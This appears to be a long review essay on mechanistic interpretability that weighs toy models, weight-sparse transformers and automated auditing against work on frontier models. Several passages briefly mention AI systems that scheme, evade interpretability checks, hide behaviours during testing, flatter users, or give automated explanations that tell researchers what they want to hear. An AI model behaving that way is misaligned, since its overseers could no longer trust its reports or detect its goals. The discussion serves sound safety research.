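Under the new strategy, researchers can follow their curiosity freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a proxy task that confirms they have learned something. The task can be as modest as correctly predicting an intervention's effect. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. The team advises people to explore settings where useful results are likely, and does not count toy models or GPT-2 small among them because their quirks may not generalise. It accepts that good projects are possible on these models but expects a stronger justification for them.

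In the comments on the post, Richard objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin replied that some people believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risks from AI, and that in his opinion such work produces the vast majority of progress in the world. Someone who agreed with him did not expect anything to "solve" the problem, but thought incremental work could still reduce the risks in major ways. Richard then clarified that he wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success researchers could recognise in advance. He thought engineering might also reduce the risks, but only with luck. Another commenter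 pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

The team had anticipated part of the objection. It acknowledged that undirected research might produce the most important insights and that some researchers should do it, though its own members disagreed about how much to do. Still, it expected too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

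The Newton comparison is a stronger argument against requiring a plan than against requiring a test, because a theory can make testable predictions long before anyone knows how to use it. The two-week limit is harder to defend for basic research. Elhage and colleagues could test predictions about their toy model of superposition immediately, but the idea took about another year to lead to sparse autoencoders for language models. Strictly requiring a practical use after two weeks might have ended the project.

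The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related complaint that trying to improve a metric crowds out trying to understand the model. The DeepMind team would probably reply that a metric can measure understanding, as when auditors try to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as his personal opinion. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. Each one gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between hypotheses, for example when a model may be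 scheming. He also expects that an explanation of why a safety method works will remain useful as models change, or will at least help people foresee when the method will fail.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs measurable progress. But while the team would judge attempts at complete explanation by what they achieve on practical tasks, Gao would judge them by increasingly strict tests of faithfulness. One such test, causal scrubbing, replaces activity inside a model with activity from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. Better scores would not by themselves show that the work makes AI safer.

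One commenter replied that a large model contains too much detail for anyone to understand fully, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would accept a reasonably reliable answer. Another commenter thought that a complete explanation might be worth ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, because models under pressure to look safe could learn to evade simpler methods. A third wanted to return to toy models and fully explain one-layer networks before moving on to two layers and then four.

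### Small models built to be understood

Gao's best evidence comes from a kind of small model that differs from both toy models and ordinary language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

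The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of model parts that could still do the task with every other part held at its average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model needed it.

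One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The model does it in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines the answer.

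The whole circuit has nine connections, whereas each of the 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' names circuit has 64 channels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model, while Gao's team could train one that was easier to explain. Gao's team also interpreted only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple, so Casper's objection about easy tasks could apply.

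The circuit for closing nested lists gives better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested from the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
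| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A cut-off between 0.10 and 0.20 works for the short lists but classifies the long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model made this mistake on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so an explanation worked out in a sparse model had predicted a fault in dense ones. This does not prove that the dense models also take an average.

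Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues therefore say that nobody will be able to build an interpretable frontier model this way. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model, and learn from it which patterns to look for in larger dense models. This depends on the same patterns appearing in both sparse and dense models, which is the universality hypothesis.

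Gao conceded that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A more encouraging paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

### Linking sparse models to dense ones

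Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activity before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and matching the dense model's usual output when a run started in one model and continued in the other.

They tested this on a four-layer dense model. On text that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

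These preliminary results show that a concept found in the sparse model can identify a useful direction in the dense one. They are weaker evidence that both models use the same circuit, because the researchers could have changed the dense model's answer without matching its mechanism. Both the prediction about long lists and the bridges carried over only to small dense models, which are very far from today's frontier. The researchers suggest that bridges to larger models cover only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal.

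### Whether large models can be explained at all

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think this is likely. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A shorter explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

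Some researchers compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They would start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to make models more honest or remove dangerous knowledge. They also consider the field's record poor, citing, for example, a study of the Chinchilla model that took months and produced only a partial explanation.

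The argument about size is convincing against short explanations of an entire model, but most researchers want to explain one behaviour at a time. A paragraph may be enough for that, even if the model also stores millions of unrelated facts. The point about unusual cases is more serious, because a short account of one behaviour can leave them out too. The bracket circuit is a counterexample, because explaining it revealed an unusual case that the model got wrong, but it comes from a small model and a simple task.

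Three months later, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) replied to sceptics in general, without naming Hendrycks. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can observe everything inside them. He also points out that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. The comparison with biology is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't answer the objection about size, because biologists' explanations are often long and full of exceptions.

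Potts's reply on practical benefits is better. He says the discovery of induction heads led to improved designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. If so, a mechanism first found in a two-layer model has helped engineers as well as people explaining larger models. But Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, it used no mechanistic analysis. Potts also advises the field not to rely only on toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the methods to something important.

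### An agenda for automation

Fazl Barez of Oxford proposes handing much more of the work to software. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an agenda from January 2026, describes a system for people who know their own field but not how AI works. For example, a doctor asks why a model suggested iron deficiency and learns that it relied on an assumption about the patient's age group. The doctor replies that the assumption is wrong for this patient, and an AI agent then:

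1. turns the reply into a hypothesis about the model's internal parts
2. finds the features or circuits responsible
3. compares ways of editing them and predicts the side effects
4. changes the model permanently
5. checks the result and reports back.

Eight research questions cover the steps from the user's question to a verified edit. Barez plans to try the system on three safety problems: whether a model's written reasoning matches what it computes, whether new abilities can be predicted during training, and how abilities combine. He would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. Activation oracles, by contrast, are only used to answer questions about a model, and their developers mainly test whether the answers are accurate.

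The system does not yet exist, and permanent edits could be dangerous. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system finds that the model has neglected jet lag, which the agenda presents as more probable. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. An edit that pushed the model towards jet lag could harm later patients, even if it worked as intended.

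*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later survey led by Barez, discusses the risks of automation more fully. If one model writes all the explanations, it can repeat the same error in every one. It may report mainly positive results or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, and people may stop checking its reports because they look thorough. If developers then use the results to improve the explaining models, the errors can reinforce themselves while the scores go up.

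The survey proposes several safeguards:

- Experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged.
- The system repeats its analysis with different models and tests some explanations by intervention.
- Auditors build features designed to fool the system.
- The system reports its error rate, measured partly on features that people have already explained.
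- Regulators treat unchecked explanations as hypotheses, and require new checks when the model changes.

At one minute per feature, one person would need more than three years to review even 5% of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. That sample would give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it would have only a 5% chance of including any particular wrong label. Testing an AI agent on features that people have already explained is also imperfect, because the agent may remember the published answers.

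### Larger models, practical tasks and automation

Moving away from toy models can involve a larger model, a more practical task or more automation, and a group can choose any of these without the others. The table shows what each group proposes.

| | Larger models | Practical tasks | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Where it is useful |
| Gao and colleagues | Not yet | Not yet | Perhaps later, for circuits too large to read |
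| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |
| Barez | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Earlier projects often made only one of these changes. The Chinchilla researchers studied a large model, but they worked mostly by hand and on one narrow question. OpenAI automated the description of neurons in GPT-2 XL, already an old model, but did not try to solve a practical problem. The Sonnet 4.5 audit involved a large model and a practical task, but its solution came from comparing two prompts.

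Success with one change is therefore little evidence for the others. The audit supports working on current models, but it doesn't show that AI agents can find circuits reliably. The disappointing results of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks don't show that completely explaining a small model is impossible. Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 advice to apply automated techniques directly to the models of interest combined two of the changes.

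*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. In their survey, Barez and colleagues consider no single approach best for every purpose and leave open how the field should divide its resources.

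## What evidence would settle the question

Google DeepMind's team judges interpretability by its results on practical tasks and Gao judges it by faithfulness, so success by one standard would not refute the other's position. To settle the dispute over toy models, both sides would have to agree in advance on a test that specifies what should carry over from the small network to the large one, which differences between the networks it must hold despite, and how to recognise it in the large one.

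### Seed, architecture, training data and scale

A toy network differs from a frontier model in its seed, architecture, training data and scale. Agreement between networks that differ in one of these ways is weak evidence about networks that differ in another.

| Difference | What a toy-model study can examine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Hundreds of runs on the same task | How much the seed matters in a language model |
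| Architecture | Small versions of most designs | Effects that appear only in large versions |
| Training data | Different artificial tasks | The effect of learning many skills from the same text |
| Scale | A narrow range of small sizes | Almost all of the gap to a frontier model |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how mixture-of-experts models complicate circuit studies. Many recent models use this design, which replaces an MLP layer with eight to 256 or more smaller ones and sends each token through only a few. Changing the activity in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes affected the answer. Researchers could build a toy mixture-of-experts model, but one with four experts might not have the same problem.

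Training data matters too. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, a network trained only on months would have had no ordinary addition to reuse.

Results can vary irregularly with model size, even within one family of models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries a model's answer when it recalls a country's capital. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters in the same family needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have led to the wrong prediction that the largest needed two heads or fewer.

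### Criteria for extending a claim

Researchers also need to define what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a claim about one model might hold in others. For previous-token heads, the claims could be:

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Other models have heads that do this job |
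| Position | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relations | They supply information to induction heads in later layers |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott thinks that only function is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Comparing the circuits in other respects is informative and can increase confidence in the comparison. A claim also needs a stated population, such as "all seeds of this design trained on this text".

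To illustrate the criteria, Trott studied nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models read ten stories at 16 points in training. For each head, the score was the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. In models of all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The larger models developed them slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The layer in which the heads formed was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

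The highest scores over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott deliberately chose easy heads and models, reasoning that generalisation should work here if it works anywhere, so a failure would have been more informative than this success.

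### Repeating a circuit study with different seeds

Chughtai and colleagues suggested looking for GPT-2 small's names circuit in language models that differ only in seed and, if the models use different mechanisms, estimating how many there are. He and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design from a project called Mistral (not the company). The five differed from each other only in seed.

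The researchers gave each model two prompts that call for different names. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the output of chosen heads at the last word with the output those heads gave on the other prompt. If the model then preferred the other prompt's name, those heads carried the answer. The researchers picked the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

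Switching the answer in more than 90% of pairs took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the five other models. At 95%, it took two heads in some of those five and three in others. In one model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. Whether the seeds agree therefore depends on the threshold. The test also covers only the last step of the names circuit and counts heads without identifying what they compute, so it does not show how many different mechanisms exist.

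Other studies have made smaller comparisons of this kind:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one extra seed reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which the specialised attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1.
- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strong agreement in the large-scale structure of four small language models with different seeds.
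- *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extended its study of heads that help with ambiguous words to nine seeds of Pythia-14M.

### How many networks are enough

Suppose a fraction q of the networks that a training recipe produces use a certain mechanism. The probability that n independent networks all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once, researchers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

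| Share of networks with the mechanism | Networks needed | Chance that five all lack it | Chance that nine all lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 14 | 33% | 13% |
| 10% | 29 | 59% | 39% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% | 63% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | 91% |

A comparison of five seeds, like He and colleagues', would more often than not miss a mechanism that one network in ten uses. Finding every mechanism in a family takes more runs than finding a particular one. If six mechanisms each appeared in 10% of networks, 46 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of finding all six.

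The same calculation gives an upper limit on how common a mechanism could be if it never appears in the sample. None of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 permutation networks learned the 6-dimensional representation. If at least 6% of such networks learned it, the chance of not seeing it in 50 runs would be less than 5%. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that this representation is rare, but not that it never occurs.

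Rare variants do occur in toy networks. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a 90% threshold, two hidden units were enough to carry the answer in ten networks, three were enough in 19, and one network required four. A random sample of ten networks would miss the four-unit network two times in three.

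The formula assumes independent runs of one recipe, but twenty-nine public models from different developers would have different recipes, and many share training data. Trott points out that existing models reflect research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models.

### Limits on testing frontier models

Repeated training is expensive even well below the frontier. *Pythia* (2023) trained one copy of each model because training with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Even 25 runs would have had a 7% chance of missing a mechanism that 10% of networks use. A frontier developer has little reason to pay for dozens of nearly identical models, so researchers will usually have only one model from each training recipe.

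This is a serious problem for cataloguing all the possible mechanisms, but a less serious one for testing a specific prediction. If researchers can intervene on a model, they can test whether it uses a predicted circuit without studying other models.

Outsiders usually can't look inside closed models, so they study open ones and hope that the closed ones are similar. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They gave 11 models true-or-false questions about short passages and calculated log P(true) − log P(false), where P is the probability a model gives to an answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this difference changed.

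For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, one model's answers explained 67% of the variance in the other's. For the effects of deleting sentences, the figure was 40%. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models recognising the right one, and adjusting for this narrowed the gap between the two figures. Attention patterns, an internal measurement, were very similar across the open models but explained almost none of the variation in how closed models reacted to deletions.

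The researchers had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models do not give users these probabilities. A test on a current frontier model therefore needs its developer's help. Outsiders could still publish a prediction and let the developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, run the interventions.

### A decisive experiment

A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. A neutral group draws ten behaviours of a large model at random from a long list, so that neither side can choose the easy ones.
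2. One team studies toy networks and publishes a prediction for each behaviour before anyone opens the large model. Each prediction names the computation, an intervention and the expected change in the model's answers.
3. A second team applies automated methods directly to the large model, without using the toy results.
4. A third team makes predictions from the model's behaviour alone.
5. People who belong to none of the teams carry out the interventions on new prompts and record what each approach cost.

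Ten successes out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, that predictions of this kind hold for at least 74% of the behaviours on the list.

Publishing claims before testing them is practical. He and colleagues registered claims about how many attention heads were enough for a task in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with the expected number of interventions. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of those. However, they had found the candidate heads by searching the same models, and the toy-model team would have to make its predictions without such a search. Shao and colleagues' method of predicting a larger model's circuit would not qualify, because it uses that model during training.

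A registered prediction must also be able to fail. McCann set pass marks before analysing the bracket network, but acknowledges that three of the four tests on the original network were bound to succeed. In two of them, the predicted and measured effects were mathematically the same quantity. The fourth test compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, and its error was 1.74 times the limit. The tests on other seeds could also have passed or failed, and those failed too. The prediction must also specify a level of description, since networks that perform addition can look alike at one level and different at another.

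The prompts need the same care. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another version, so two teams could disagree because they used different prompts. Using too few prompts can also mislead. In tests by He and colleagues, they searched for a set of heads that passed a threshold when even the best set fell half a percentage point short. They wrongly found a passing set in 38% of cases with 100 prompts per set, and in 16% with 2,000. Their own method collects evidence until the chance of a false claim is below a fixed limit, and it made no such mistakes in 3,600 trials.

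The experiment needs several controls. Automated feature descriptions should score better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights. Intervening on the predicted heads should have more effect than intervening on randomly chosen ones, and researchers should repeat the random choice many times because a single draw can be unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one random set of heads in Pythia-1B gave 36%, while eight other sets averaged 8%. The team that sees only the model's behaviour is also a control, which matters because Karvonen and colleagues' agent predicted the effects of edits just as well from a transcript alone as with interpretability tools.

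This experiment mainly tests whether mechanisms transfer. To test whether methods transfer, the second team could compare tools developed on toy networks with tools developed without toy networks. Testing a concept like superposition requires a separate measurable prediction, such as how quickly loss falls as a model gets wider.

### Comparing the costs

A correct prediction from a toy network may still not be worth its cost. Suppose the toy study costs T, checking its prediction in one large model costs c, and explaining that model from scratch with automated tools costs A. If the prediction holds in a fraction p of models and the team uses automated analysis for the rest, the total for N models is

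T + N(c + (1 − p)A).

Automated analysis of all N models takes NA hours, so the toy study saves time only if T < N(pA − c). Suppose the toy study takes 400 hours (T), automated analysis takes 50 hours per model (A), and checking the prediction takes 10 hours per model (c). If the prediction always holds, the toy study saves time when there are more than ten models. If it holds in half of them, the study saves time only with 27 or more, and if it holds in a fifth or fewer, the study never saves time.

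These numbers are invented, but they show why both sides need to report their failures as well as their successes. The comparison is fair only if the automated explanations pass the same causal tests. Automated analysis of a large model may also take a lot of computation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training one kind of substitute model for a 9-billion-parameter language model can take thousands of hours of processor time, and detailed circuit searches can be impractical on frontier models.

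### What each result would favour

| Result | Favours |
|---|---|
| Toy predictions pass the causal tests, do better than the controls and reduce the total cost | Toy models |
| Automated explanations pass, while toy predictions fail or save nothing | Automation |
| Predictions from behaviour alone do as well as both | Neither |
| Both kinds of explanation fail the causal tests | Neither |
| The winner changes with the threshold or the prompts | Neither, until researchers agree on a definition |

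The results could also differ between behaviours. Predictions from toy models might hold for copying earlier text but fail for arithmetic. Researchers would then need to find out which kinds of behaviour in frontier systems they can predict from toy models. Even if automation worked better, researchers may still need toy models to check the automated tools.

A win for the behaviour-only team would be harder to interpret, because it would show only that looking inside the model added nothing for these ten behaviours, all of which the team could observe. Safety researchers also worry about behaviour that a model hides during testing. To test this, the neutral group could have someone train a hidden behaviour into a copy of the large model and ask all three teams to find it. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arose on its own.
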